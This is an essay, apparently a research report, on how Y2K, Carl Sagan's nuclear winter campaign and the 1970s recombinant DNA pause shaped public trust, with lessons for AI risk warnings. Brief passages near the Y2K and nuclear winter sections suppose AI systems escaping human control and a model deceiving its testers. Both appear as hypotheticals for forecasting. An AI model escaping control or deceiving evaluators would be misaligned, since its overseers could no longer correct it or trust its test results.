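Cost estimates for the United States differ by a factor of more than two, partly because there was no agreed way to make them. A common method was to allow a dollar for each line of code, but prices changed too much for that to be reliable. Thomas reports that repairs cost $1 to $2 a line in 1996 and that people expected more than $4 by 1998, but that automatic tools eventually cut the price to a few pennies. For a company with ten million lines, a drop from $4 a line to a few pennies would reduce the bill from $40 million to perhaps $500,000.

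The totals also include new computers that companies would have bought a few years later anyway. The Australian figure may be too high. Australia's federal government spent about A$544 million, less than 5 per cent of the supposed national total, even though Quiggin thought it had been more systematic than anyone else.

### Failures in tests and in use

Some of the best evidence that the fault was real comes from several tests, described by Thomas, in which engineers set a machine's clock forward. In 1997 Chrysler tried this at one of its assembly plants, and the security system would not let anyone in or out. In mid-1998 a Swedish utility tried it at a nuclear plant, where the computers didn't recognise the date and shut down the reactor. Other checks showed that Britain's Rapier missiles would not have fired at attacking aircraft, and that about a tenth of Visa's card terminals could not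 handle cards expiring after 1999.

A failed test does not always mean there would have been a disaster. The Swedish reactor shut down, which is safer than running with malfunctioning computers. Quiggin points out that engineers usually design important equipment to fail safely, like the barriers at a level crossing, which drop when the power goes off. Some failures are still unsafe, such as a missile that won't fire.

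The food company Kraft tested 832 of the small computers that control its factory machinery. About a tenth of them used dates, and roughly three of those had faults. But Kraft classed all 832 as critical because it has to destroy any food it can't be sure was properly cooked.

Hundreds of computer problems were reported in January 2000, most of them minor. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 for renting a film for 100 years. A South Korean court summoned 170 people to appear on 4 January 1900. In the United States, $50 million in Medicare payments arrived a day late. The Senate committee compiled a long list, but could not verify every report or prove that Y2K had caused the problems. Some entries, such as a half-hour power cut in Carson City, Nevada, may have been unrelated.

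The Pentagon had one serious failure. Shortly after midnight Greenwich time, a ground station could no longer process data from a group of intelligence satellites. According to the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (2000), this lasted two to three hours, after which a backup handled the most important work. Hamre said that the system had passed its checks, but that engineers couldn't fully rehearse the real conditions because the satellites would be in different positions on the night. Thomas blames a faulty Y2K repair and says that very little data arrived for several days afterwards. According to Deseret News' *Pentagon downplays Y2K satellite glitch*, the *Chicago Tribune* reported that photographic satellites had been nearly blind for almost three days, which the Pentagon denied.

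People suffered much greater harm in Sheffield, in northern England. A laboratory at the Northern General Hospital used a program to estimate a pregnant woman's risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. The program combined blood-test results with her age at delivery, which it calculated from her date of birth. Starting on 1 January 2000, it got the age wrong. Women at high risk could have a more definitive test, so a wrong result could deprive them of that choice. One woman, Jane Green, was told that her risk was 1 in 1,320, but Liability Risk and Insurance's *Down's syndrome risks* gives the corrected figure as 1 in 80.

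Chozos reconstructs the episode from the official inquiry in *Error handling in NHS screening programmes*. The laboratory wrongly classed 158 high-risk women as low-risk. Two of them gave birth to children with Down's syndrome, and two had late abortions. The Independent's *Millennium bug caused error in Down's screening* reported four births and two abortions.

A nurse at another hospital had noticed by mid-January that too few high-risk results were coming back. She then found a low-risk result for a woman whose age alone should have made her high-risk. She phoned the laboratory, where a member of staff asked the colleague who had done the Y2K tests. The colleague said everything was fine, and nobody recorded the call in the book for abnormal results. In the spring a midwife at a third hospital raised the same concern. The staff became suspicious in May, when they corrected a woman's date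 of birth and her risk did not change. The fault had gone uncorrected for almost five months, but once the man who maintained the program looked at it, he found and fixed it in 37 minutes.

### Whether the money was needed

Quiggin thinks most of the money was wasted. This is not just hindsight, because he argued in a newspaper in September 1999 that the bug might never cause trouble. He would have repaired the few systems that had to run continuously and fixed the rest only when they failed, a policy called "fix on failure".

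His best evidence comes from countries and firms that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body did not meet until February 1999. That November a British organisation, Taskforce 2000, advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Nothing serious happened in any of those countries. Eastern Europe, which had almost ignored the problem, also had few difficulties, as did many small firms that had done nothing.

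Quiggin also argued that people could have known this by the middle of 1999. Many organisations had already begun their 2000 financial year, so their accounting programs were handling the new dates. Gartner expected 35 per cent of failures to occur in 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Nobody had reported the failure of a critical system, so that ratio implied there would be none in 2000.

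This second argument relies heavily on a lack of reports. The American authorities replied that more than 70 per cent of companies surveyed before the New Year had already had Y2K glitches, though the public had heard of almost none. Accounting programs are also a poor guide to machines that use only the current date. In December 1999 some British card terminals began rejecting valid cards because the terminals processed dates four working days ahead, and retailers claimed to have lost $5 million in sales.

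The Senate committee admitted that it was surprised by how well other countries had done. It thought it had underestimated how much late repair work those countries had done and how much multinational companies had helped. Countries that started late could use American tools and experience, and suppliers had already corrected much of the shared software. Many organisations put extra staff on duty or worked by hand over the New Year. Some only turned their clocks back, which postponed the fault.

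The committee also noted the argument that the United States depended more on computers. Quiggin calls this explanation absurd for Italy, where computers were everywhere. He adds that countries with older machines should have had more trouble.

Italy had made some preparations, however. Thomas quotes a comparison by the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations. It divided each country's spending in 1999 by its number of telephone lines, a rough measure of how many digital systems the country had. The United States spent about $195 a line, Italy $97 and Venezuela $38. Italy also had failures. Computers at the Naples and Venice courthouses broke down, and a court in Bari accidentally erased its records for 1999.

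The comparison covers only one year, and it probably makes the two countries look more alike than they were. By International Data Corporation's figures, the Americans spent $34 billion in 1999 and $134 billion altogether. If Italy spent almost nothing before 1999, the Americans spent about eight times as much per line over the whole period. Some of the difference paid for tools that the Italians later used, and not every country could have waited for another to make them. But Australia could have waited, as Quiggin says. It is also hard to believe that the Americans got eight times the protection.

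The evidence from small firms supports both sides. The committee's list includes malfunctions at more than 15 per cent of small businesses in France, so the fault was common, but those firms evidently coped. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* reports that Bennett thought failures abroad were worse than they looked because many people were too embarrassed to report them. He may be right, but a failure that a company could keep secret was probably not a catastrophe.

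Fixing a program only after it fails depends on somebody noticing the failure. A shopkeeper can see that the tills have stopped, but the Sheffield program kept producing plausible numbers, and the delay did far more harm than 37 minutes of repair could have. The case is also weak evidence for mass testing, since the laboratory had already tested the program for Y2K and staff dismissed the nurse's warning because of the result.

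The committee defended the spending by pointing to what people knew in 1998 and early 1999. Experts then expected 2 to 3 per cent of embedded chips, the small processors inside other equipment, to fail. By the last quarter of 1999, when companies had already spent most of the money, tests had cut the estimate to 0.001 per cent. A British government report had estimated that there were about 7 billion embedded systems in the world, so the forecast fell, roughly, from at least 140 million failures to 70,000. The committee's defence is fair for the early decisions but weak for any work that people began late in 1999 because of the old figure.

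Almost everyone who judged the matter had a reason to reach the conclusion they did. Bennett's committee was assessing its own campaign. When a reporter asked Hamre whether the country had overreacted, he answered "Absolutely not" and argued that nobody would tolerate failures in national defence. That argument justifies repairing satellites, but not cash registers. Managers also had a reason to favour repairs. If they skipped them and something failed, they could expect blame, and in America a lawsuit, but they were unlikely to be punished for spending too much. Quiggin thinks this explains why the English-speaking countries, where people sue more readily, spent so heavily.

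Thomas concedes that some suppliers made customers replace equipment that never contained a clock, and that people exaggerated the threat, partly to sell services and partly because they thought they had to exaggerate to get attention. Quiggin would have repaired critical systems vigorously, so the two disagree about how many systems were critical. A commenter on Quiggin's later post *Y2K* had worked on the repairs and suspected that Australia's welfare payments would have failed without them, perhaps for hours or days. This is far short of social collapse, but few governments would risk leaving millions of people unpaid.

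I think the repairs prevented many costly failures and a few dangerous ones. But the predictions of collapse were wrong mainly because embedded chips were almost unaffected, and the repairs were not the reason for that. A large part of the money probably bought very little safety, though nobody has shown how large a part.

### What evidence could settle it

Comparing people who used the same software is a better way to find out what the repairs achieved than comparing countries, because Italy and the United States differed in too many other ways. There was a small natural experiment of this kind in January 2000. CyberCash had offered merchants a free upgrade to its card-payment software. Some merchants didn't install it, and their customers paid twice for the same purchase. A trucking firm in Portland that had skipped an upgrade to its accounting software couldn't open its accounts.

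These cases are good evidence that the upgrades worked, and they suggest what happened without them. Double charging is a nuisance that a bank can reverse. If someone had made the same comparison for hospital equipment, power stations and payroll systems, we would have a much better estimate of what the spending achieved.

Companies could also have kept an unrepaired copy of each important program and run it with the clock set forward. Many did something like this to find faults, but they would also have needed to record how long staff took to notice each fault, whether staff could work around it, and what harm it would have done in the meantime.

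Somebody other than the organisations concerned would need to supply the records. Australia, Britain, Germany and 29 other countries reported no incidents to the international Y2K centre, although reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Australia's account of its A$12 billion programme was 17 pages long, and Quiggin complains that neither Australia nor the United States properly compared the costs and benefits afterwards.

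### How "Y2K" came to mean a false alarm

Y2K's reputation as a false alarm formed within days. Rankin (2000), in the New Zealand column *Rankin On Thursday* of 6 January, noted that some people were already calling the bug a conspiracy by computer consultants. The host of History Fix's *Y2K with Peter de Jager* was 11 at the time and recalls deciding on 1 January that it had been a hoax.

In 2005 Quiggin wrote that most people accepted that the sceptics had been right. In his blog post *An echo of Y2K* (John Q, 2009), he called Y2K a "fiasco" but contrasted this largely spurious problem with the "all too real" one of climate change. But Thomas complained in 2017 that other people used Y2K as a reason to ignore experts on climate change. Bowen had written his explanation of the bug in 2015 because a columnist in *The Australian* implied that it was a hoax.

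Commentators have compared fears about AI to Y2K, but they mean different things by it. Willies (2026), in *The AI Scare Is Y2K on Steroids*, accepts that the bug was real but objects to the spending frenzy that fear produced. He thinks corporations are profiting from anxiety about AI in the same way. In September the columnist Strom (2026), in *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID Rolled Up*, suggested that somebody had planned the panic over AI, but admitted there was no direct proof. On the same day, in *Just Because the AI Doomerism Is Overhyped*, Strom (2026) warned of real dangers from cyberattacks, control of information and economic disruption. Smith (2026), in *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*, wants the country to modernise, "but safely".

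These columns show that anyone who wants to play down a warning can compare it to Y2K, but not that Y2K made people trust experts less. To show that, someone would need to have asked the same questions about trust before and after the New Year, ideally in both Italy and the United States. A columnist may already doubt the dangers of AI and cite Y2K only to illustrate that doubt.

There is also little sign that the reputation hurt the field. Unlike Drexler, the people who warned about Y2K did not lose their standing with the officials and executives who mattered to them. The Senate committee found that managers took computer security more seriously afterwards, and Thomas says more companies appointed a chief information officer who reported to the board. The committee and Thomas both had reasons to look for benefits, but executives who had just paid for a complete list of their company's computers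 are likely to remember Y2K differently from people who were children at the time and only saw that nothing happened.

### Recording AI warnings before the outcome

If AI companies and governments take precautions and no catastrophe follows, people will have the same argument about AI. Recording specific forecasts now could make it easier to settle. For example, a forecaster who expects AI to help criminals break into hospitals should name a date and give two probabilities, one with the proposed safeguards and one without. People could then at least partly check the forecast, using the probability for whichever case occurred. Koskinen's forecast covered only what would happen without further repairs, so nobody could check it against what did happen.

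Near misses need recording too, including those that seem trivial. The nurse in Sheffield had the right evidence in January, and if someone had made a written note of her call, the next person to hear from a worried midwife could have connected the two reports. An AI company could keep a log of strange model behaviour, open it to outside reviewers, and forbid staff to close an entry just because the model has passed its tests.

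It would help to promise disclosure before an embarrassing failure occurs. The Pentagon normally says nothing about its spy satellites, but Hamre said he revealed the failure because the Clinton administration had committed itself to openness about Y2K, according to CBS News (2000). A 1998 federal law also limited companies' liability for Y2K information they shared in good faith. A similar law might persuade AI companies to publish the tests their models fail, although it should not protect a company that knew about a danger and released the model anyway.

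Keeping an unrepaired copy for comparison is harder with AI. An old payroll program is harmless in storage, but criminals may want to steal a model that lacks safeguards. Researchers could make the comparison inside a secure laboratory and publish only the results.

Y2K was also unusually easy to judge. Everyone knew what the fault was and when it would cause failures, and a complete repair was possible. Nobody can give a date by which dangerous AI will either have appeared or been ruled out. A warning about AI that sets no deadline could be repeated indefinitely without being proved wrong, and critics would be right to complain about that.

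## Nuclear winter and Carl Sagan's public campaign

Scientists can't test the effects of a nuclear war in advance the way engineers could test for the Y2K fault by setting a clock forward. In 1983 five American scientists used a computer model to argue that such a war would leave much of the world dark and frozen for months. One of them named this result "nuclear winter". Another, the astronomer Carl Sagan, announced it in a Sunday magazine before the scientific paper came out, and soon used it to argue for scrapping most nuclear weapons. By 1994 research on the subject had almost stopped, although nobody had refuted the basic idea.

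### How burning cities could cool the Earth

A nuclear explosion over a city can start fires across many square kilometres. Their smoke contains soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, so smoke that stays there does little lasting harm to the climate. A nuclear winter can only happen if a lot of soot reaches the stratosphere.

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) describes two ways smoke from a nuclear war could rise high into the atmosphere. The fires may merge into a firestorm, whose hot central column draws in wind from every side and carries smoke upwards. Sunlight then heats the soot, which warms the air around it and rises further. Scientists have seen sunlight lift smoke this way but still understand the process poorly.

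Soot in the stratosphere is above nearly all the rain, so it can stay there for years and spread around the world. If one layer of soot lets through 20 per cent of the sunlight, two such layers let through 4 per cent and three let through 0.8 per cent. The first soot therefore cools the ground a lot, but once the sky is dark, more soot cools it only a little further.

Land cools much faster than the oceans, and crops would fail well before the ground froze. In *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) pointed out that the 1815 eruption of Tambora cooled the world by only about 1°C, yet the freezes that followed were so severe that people called 1816 "the year without a summer". A fall of 12 to 15°C would wipe out American wheat and maize even if the war left the farms untouched. Countries far from the fighting could starve too, since many relied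 on imported grain; Japan, for example, bought 75 per cent of its food abroad.

### The 1983 paper

The scientists got the idea partly from Mars. A dust storm was covering the planet when the Mariner 9 spacecraft arrived in late 1971, and the surface was much colder than usual. In *Nuclear Winter*, Sagan (1983) recalled that he and two NASA colleagues then calculated how far volcanic dust should lower the Earth's temperature, and got roughly the right answer. In 1982 the chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that a nuclear war would also produce enormous amounts of smoke.

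Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) combined the dust and the smoke in a paper in *Science* on 23 December 1983. Scientists usually call the paper TTAPS, from the initials of Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan. Their one-dimensional model followed a single column of air. It calculated how particles moved up and down and how much light they absorbed, but not how winds carried them around the globe.

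The team ran the model for several dozen possible wars. The main one used 5,000 megatons (a megaton equals a million tons of TNT) in about 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the explosive power aimed at cities and industry. In the model, daylight fell to a few per cent of normal. The abstract of *Nuclear winter* gives land temperatures of −15 to −25°C for many wars of several thousand megatons.

Nuclear tests had already released hundreds of megatons into the atmosphere without any such cooling. Sagan said this was because the tests took place over many years, on deserts, atolls and tundra, where there was little to burn.

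The results depended heavily on guesses about fire. In the main case, fires burn 12,000 square kilometres of inner cities and consume 10 grams of material per square centimetre. Of that material, 1.1 per cent rises as smoke, which comes to about 13 million tonnes. Another 230,000 square kilometres of suburbs burn less intensely but give off about 124 million tonnes. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at about 100 million tonnes. If the suburbs produced half as much smoke as he assumed, the total would be about 75 million tonnes, which is below that threshold.

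The most surprising result was that a war of only 100 megatons, with 1,000 warheads exploding over city centres, could make temperatures fall almost as low as in the main case. But the scientists assumed that 3.3 per cent of the material burned in that war became smoke, three times the figure for inner cities in the main case.

Sagan knew that modelling the atmosphere as a single column of air exaggerated the cold. Preliminary estimates suggested that winds would reduce the fall in temperature by about 30 per cent, for example from a drop of 40°C to one of 30°C. He left this correction out of his article to provide "a small margin of safety". He also left out effects that would have made things worse, such as soot lasting longer in dry upper air.

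### From *Parade* to disarmament

Sagan's article appeared in the magazine *Parade* on 30 October 1983, nearly eight weeks before the paper in *Science*. Smithsonian magazine's *When Carl Sagan Warned the World About Nuclear Winter* says that *Parade* went to more than 10 million Americans. The scientists also held a public meeting in Washington on 31 October. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) reports a promoter's view that the timing helped, because journalists back from the American invasion of Grenada needed something else to write about.

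The findings had received some review before Sagan publicized them, from almost 100 scientists at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that April. In *Parade*, he told readers that the effects might turn out to be more modest. But he also wrote that the remaining arguments were about "points of detail", which was too strong a claim when scientists had barely begun to check the result with three-dimensional models.

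The *Parade* article argued that the superpowers had far more weapons than they needed for deterrence, but it set no target for cuts. Sagan set one in *Foreign Affairs* that winter. He estimated "very roughly" that 500 to 2,000 warheads could trigger the catastrophe, and wanted the world to get below that level as quickly as possible. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 18,000 strategic warheads between them, so they would have had to scrap at least 89 per cent.

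Sagan opened the same article by writing that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence" than other claims. His threshold did not meet that standard, because by his own account a few hundred explosions over cities might be enough to cause a nuclear winter, but it might take 2,000 to 3,000 large ones at missile silos. Scouras and colleagues add that a country with fewer warheads would probably drop cities from its target list last, so a large cut in weapons might reduce soot much less.

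He did consider alternatives. Countries could promise not to target cities, but they could change the coordinates within an hour of an inspection. They could also build small warheads that burrow before exploding and so start fewer fires, but these would be ideal for a surprise attack.

He also argued that a country that destroyed its enemy in a surprise attack might freeze its own people, even if the enemy never fired back. This argument did not need a precise threshold. The risk could deter a leader who was not certain of it, and someone who opposed disarmament could accept the argument.

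### Milder estimates and political attacks

Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider of the National Center for Atmospheric Research soon offered a milder forecast. They used a three-dimensional model, in which winds spread the smoke and the oceans help keep the land warm. According to the American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), Schneider and Thompson explained in a widely read article that a war was more likely to bring a ruinous "nuclear fall" than an apocalyptic winter. The article appeared in 1986 in *Foreign Affairs*, which had also published Sagan's demand for disarmament.

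The correction was large, but the revised estimates still pointed to a threat to farming. According to Scouras and colleagues, improved models in the early 1990s still predicted that land would cool by 10 to 20°C on average. An ice age typically cools the Earth by about 10°C. But anyone who remembered the figure of −25°C from *Parade* could easily take the term "nuclear fall" as a retraction.

Edward Teller, a physicist at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory who had helped to develop the hydrogen bomb, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, notes that Teller did not deny that a war could cool the climate, but argued that nobody knew enough to say by how much. Teller had an interest in the answer, because Livermore stood to gain from spending on new weapons, but he was right about the uncertainty. Sagan had thanked him, among many others,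 for discussing or reviewing the *Foreign Affairs* article.

Some of the harshest criticism came from people who also wanted fewer weapons. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a post on a blog hostile to Sagan, quotes the president of the Council for a Livable World, an arms control group, as calling the publicity campaign "the worst example of the misrepresentation of science to the public in my memory". The blogger chose the quotation to embarrass Sagan, but a complaint from an arms control advocate is harder to dismiss than one from Teller.

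The US government accepted much of Sagan's model. According to news reports collected by Retro Report, a National Academy of Sciences panel agreed with Sagan in December 1984, and the Pentagon accepted the theory as valid the following March. But the Pentagon concluded that the United States needed to maintain deterrence as carefully as ever, and President Reagan used nuclear winter to justify the Strategic Defense Initiative, his plan for a missile shield. The government could still reject Sagan's policy because the model did not cover how best to prevent a war.

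### The Kuwait oil fires

In January 1991, when Iraq was threatening to burn Kuwait's oil wells, Sagan warned that the smoke might rise high enough to disrupt farming across much of South Asia. On the television programme *Nightline*, he compared the likely effects to those of Tambora, the volcano he had written about in 1983.

Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells, and firefighters capped the last one in November. Near the fires, the smoke made noon as dark as night, and temperatures over the Persian Gulf fell by several degrees. But little of the smoke reached the stratosphere, and South Asia's harvests were unharmed. Sagan admitted this in his 1995 book *The Demon-Haunted World*.

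The failure counted against one step in the theory, that sunlight will lift smoke from low altitudes into the stratosphere. It is much weaker evidence about a burning city. Hundreds of wells scattered across a desert do not form a firestorm, so the smoke lacked the powerful central updraft that the theory relies on. Sagan could have explained this difference before the fires started, but afterwards the explanation sounded like an excuse.

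### Why the research faded

Scouras and colleagues counted publications on nuclear winter from 1982 to 2020. The number peaked soon after the TTAPS paper, fell to one or two a year by 1987, and dropped to almost nothing by 1994. They attribute the decline mainly to the end of the Cold War, but also to the lack of practical policies, the mixture of science and politics, and persistent uncertainty.

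The dates only partly support these explanations. The Berlin Wall did not fall until 1989, so the end of the Cold War cannot explain a decline that had already happened by 1987. It is a good explanation for the second drop, since interest in all nuclear questions fell at the same time. The milder estimates fit the earlier decline better, but some decline was likely anyway, because many scientists had rushed to publish when the idea was new. The numbers are also small, and they cover only studies that met the reviewers' criteria.

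The historian Lawrence Badash summarised his long account of the dispute in an online post, *Lawrence Badash's "A Nuclear Winter's Tale"* (Badash, 2009). He reports that NASA managers let their scientists study nuclear winter but cautioned them not to talk about nuclear war, and that Sagan's skill with the media particularly worried the managers. Yet the Defense Department "quietly and with integrity" paid for much of the research. Badash says the funding was later lost to budget cuts, which doesn't mean that officials cut it to punish Sagan.

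Badash was not neutral. *The Long Cold Nuclear Winter*, a review by his former student Hamblin (2012), describes his allegiance as split between scientific objectivity and moral principle. But his praise for the Pentagon's funding is more believable because he was unsympathetic to Reagan's arms policy.

Of the three tests for blaming a warning, Sagan's campaign best fits the one about whether people cited it. Scouras and colleagues found that the politics gave some officials "a ready excuse" to ignore the science. The campaign also hurt Sagan's reputation. According to a review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, two of his biographers passed over the episode as an "embarrassing misadventure".

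The case is weaker when we ask what would have happened without the campaign. Scientists had already tried keeping quiet, which protected their reputations but produced little research. The American Institute of Physics describes an unpublicised 1956 study by the US Weather Bureau, which found it conceivable that nuclear war could start an ice age. In 1975 a National Academy of Sciences panel thought the effects would probably fall within the normal variation of the climate, and most experts paid little attention to the subject.

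I think the campaign hurt Sagan's standing somewhat and gave officials an excuse they would have wanted anyway. But the end of the Cold War probably did more to keep the field short of money for so long.

### New models since 2007

Interest in nuclear winter revived when Alan Robock, Brian Toon and others modelled a war between India and Pakistan. Their climate models were much better than Sagan's and could track the smoke around the world for years. They found that even a war with a total explosive yield of little more than a megaton could change the climate more than anything in recorded history.

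Michael Mills and colleagues got similar results in 2014. In 2018 Jon Reisner's team at Los Alamos, another American weapons laboratory, simulated the same war with the same climate model but found no nuclear winter. The teams disagreed about how high the smoke would rise. Reisner's team simulated the fire itself and found that much less soot rose high enough to last. Robock, Toon and a colleague replied that the simulated fire was not typical of a dense city, which would have more to burn and might produce a firestorm. A Livermore team then ran its own simulation.

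| War | Modellers | Cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Major war, 150 million tonnes of smoke | Robock and others, 2007 | 7–8°C, with 45% less rain and snow |
| India–Pakistan | Robock, Toon and others, 2007 | 1.25°C, with 10% less rain and snow |
| India–Pakistan | Mills and colleagues, 2014 | 1.1°C in the first year, 1.6°C at most |
| India–Pakistan | Reisner's team at Los Alamos, 2018 | Small and mostly brief |
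| India–Pakistan | Livermore team, 2020 | Larger than Reisner found, but shorter than Mills found |

Ross attributes the dispute to who employs the scientists. University researchers tend to find severe cooling, which makes a surprise attack look suicidal, while the laboratories that design America's weapons tend to play it down. The suspicion is reasonable, but the pattern is imperfect. The Livermore result falls between the two sides, and two other Livermore scientists, Michael MacCracken and John Walton, had supported the TTAPS predictions in 1984. The university scientists are not disinterested either, since several of their papers end with calls for disarmament.

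Congress asked for an official review, which the National Academies published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee set out four possible wars, with 2,000, 400, 150 and 1 warheads, for other scientists to model. It did no modelling of its own and did not predict how much any of these wars would cool the Earth.

The National Academies committee thought scientists could simulate the climate fairly well but understood fires much less. Old city fires may be a poor guide, because builders now use different materials. That matters for the 2007 studies, which assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres because the Hiroshima bomb had. The committee also noted that any plausible war today would involve far fewer warheads than the wars Sagan studied. It recommended that several teams model the same wars and compare results, as climate scientists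 routinely do.

A United Nations scientific panel is also studying the effects of nuclear war and expects to publish in 2027. It will be the UN's first study of the subject since 1988, when the UN accepted a report on the climatic effects without dissent, according to The Scientist's *Nuclear Winter*. At the end of 2026, 43 years after the *Parade* article, the main scientific question is still how much soot would rise and how high.

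### Whether the campaign changed policy

Sagan's admirers say he helped make nuclear war less likely. *When the People's Astronomer Risked his Reputation*, published by NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits his *Parade* article with changing the debate about whether anyone could win such a war.

The most direct evidence comes from the leaders' own statements. In February 1985 Reagan said that "a great many reputable scientists" thought a nuclear war would have no victor. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became the Soviet leader a month later, said in a 2000 interview that the American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. The two men later signed a treaty banning a whole class of nuclear missiles.

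This evidence is suggestive but not strong. Gorbachev was speaking some 15 years later and had reason to describe his decisions as a moral response to science. He also needed to cut military spending. Before the *Parade* article appeared, Reagan had already said that nobody could win a nuclear war. Scouras and colleagues found no definitive evidence that nuclear winter significantly affected either government's decision to reduce its arsenal.

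At the time, Soviet officials mostly used the theory against the United States. The political scientist Leon Goure told Congress in 1984 that they cited it as a reason for Americans to accept Soviet arms proposals. He saw no public sign that it had affected Soviet military doctrine or civil defence. The theory could still have influenced Soviet officials in private without outsiders being able to tell.

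There is better evidence that the campaign got Congress to ask questions. In 1985 Congress ordered the Pentagon to review the science and its implications for policy, and in 1986 it asked for the report again. It also required the government to discuss joint studies with the Soviet Union. Sagan doesn't deserve all the credit, because Congress had held a hearing on Crutzen and Birks's work in September 1982, more than a year before his *Parade* article. A quieter announcement would probably have drawn some official attention, but less than the campaign did.

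### Models and policy demands in AI

Sagan used an uncertain number to argue for a single policy, disarmament. This gave opponents of disarmament a reason to attack the model, and the milder estimate weakened his case even though it still implied widespread hunger. People who warn about AI can make the same mistake. Suppose a forecaster calculates that AI systems will escape human control by 2029 and uses this to argue for a complete halt to development. If a better model moves the date to 2035, opponents will say the case for a halt has collapsed, and officials may lose interest in the danger as well.

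The forecaster would do better to show which policies make sense across the whole range of estimates. Stronger security for AI models may be worth paying for whether the danger arrives in 2029 or 2035, while a halt might be justified only if the danger is near. Sagan's argument about surprise attacks met this standard because it applied even to leaders who doubted his exact temperature estimates. A drastic demand can still be right, but whoever makes it should say how much it depends on the forecasting model and publish known corrections even when they weaken the case.

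Sagan was right to make a public forecast about Kuwait that events could prove wrong, and he admitted his error when they did. His mistake was to let people treat the oil fires as a test of the whole theory. An AI researcher who predicts that a model will deceive its testers should say beforehand which part of the larger argument the test covers. If the model behaves honestly, that might count against the claim that today's training methods produce deception, but not against every other reason for worry.

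## Two fields that early warnings did not ruin: genetic engineering and asteroid defence

Grey goo, the cancelled geoengineering tests, Y2K and nuclear winter are famous partly because something went wrong, so they can illustrate how a warning does damage but not how often warnings do damage.

Suppose experts warn of a catastrophe in 100 young fields, and the warnings damage 10 of them. Historians write about 8 of those 10, because a ruined field makes a good story, but only 8 of the 90 that carried on as before. Anyone who reads all 16 histories may conclude that warnings damage half the fields they concern, when the true rate is 10 per cent. To find out whether the warnings caused the damage, researchers would also need to know how often fields are damaged without a warning. If 10 in 100 of those fields also lost funding or standing, the warnings made no difference.

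Nobody has compiled such a list. Genetic engineering and asteroid defence can't supply the missing rate either, because people remember them for having turned out well. But they show that a frightening early warning need not ruin a field, and comparing them with the damaged fields gives some clues about why these two escaped.

### The pause on recombinant DNA

Recombinant DNA is DNA from different organisms that scientists have joined together. Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* describes the usual method. Many bacteria carry small loops of DNA, called plasmids, besides their main chromosome. An enzyme cuts open a plasmid and cuts up DNA from another species, such as a frog. When scientists mix the two, some of the loops close with a piece of frog DNA inside. The scientists put one of these loops back into a bacterium, which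 copies the loop every time it divides. The foreign piece usually makes up less than a thousandth of the bacterium's DNA.

The alarm over genetic engineering began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course about a plan to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*. The cancer researcher Robert Pollack phoned Berg to object, because *E. coli* also lives in the human gut. According to *An Absolute Good?* (2025), an essay in the history of science magazine *Distillations*, Berg was indignant but held back. Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer made the technique much easier. Other scientists then began ringing Berg for materials, and he found that some hadn't thought about the risks at all.

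In a July 1974 letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. The eleven signatories included Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA. They said they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of the research, to set up a committee on the hazards, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

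The request was narrow, and scientists could expect to reconsider it within months. Some protested, but everyone observed the pause, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

### Asilomar and the containment levels

About 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) reconstructs the meeting day by day. Watson had changed his mind and wanted to end the pause without the detailed restrictions that one working group proposed. The scientists were still arguing on the third evening, when a panel of lawyers explained who might be liable if an experiment hurt somebody. One lawyer suggested that the US secretary of labor could get the final say over their research. This made the scientists more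 determined to agree on their own rules. The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and only four or five people, including Watson and Cohen, voted against it the next day.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the agreement that most experiments could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The precautions should be strictest at first and change as scientists learned more. A few experiments would still have to wait, including any that used genes for toxins or DNA from highly dangerous germs.

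NIH turned these principles into guidelines in the summer of 1976. The guidelines set a level of physical containment (P) and a level of biological containment (EK) for each type of experiment.

| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| P1 | Ordinary good practice, as in a hospital laboratory |
| P2 | Extra precautions, such as safety cabinets for some operations |
| P3 | Air flows inwards through the whole laboratory |
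| P4 | Airlocks, showers on leaving, and airtight cabinets with built-in gloves |
| EK1 | The standard K-12 strain of *E. coli*, which is unlikely to settle in the human bowel |
| EK2 | A weakened K-12 strain, of which about 1 in 100 million survives outside the laboratory |
| EK3 | An EK2 strain that has also passed safety tests in animals |

Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge in England, had championed biological containment at Asilomar. Biological containment protects people even when physical barriers fail. If somebody spilled a billion EK2 bacteria, only about ten would survive.

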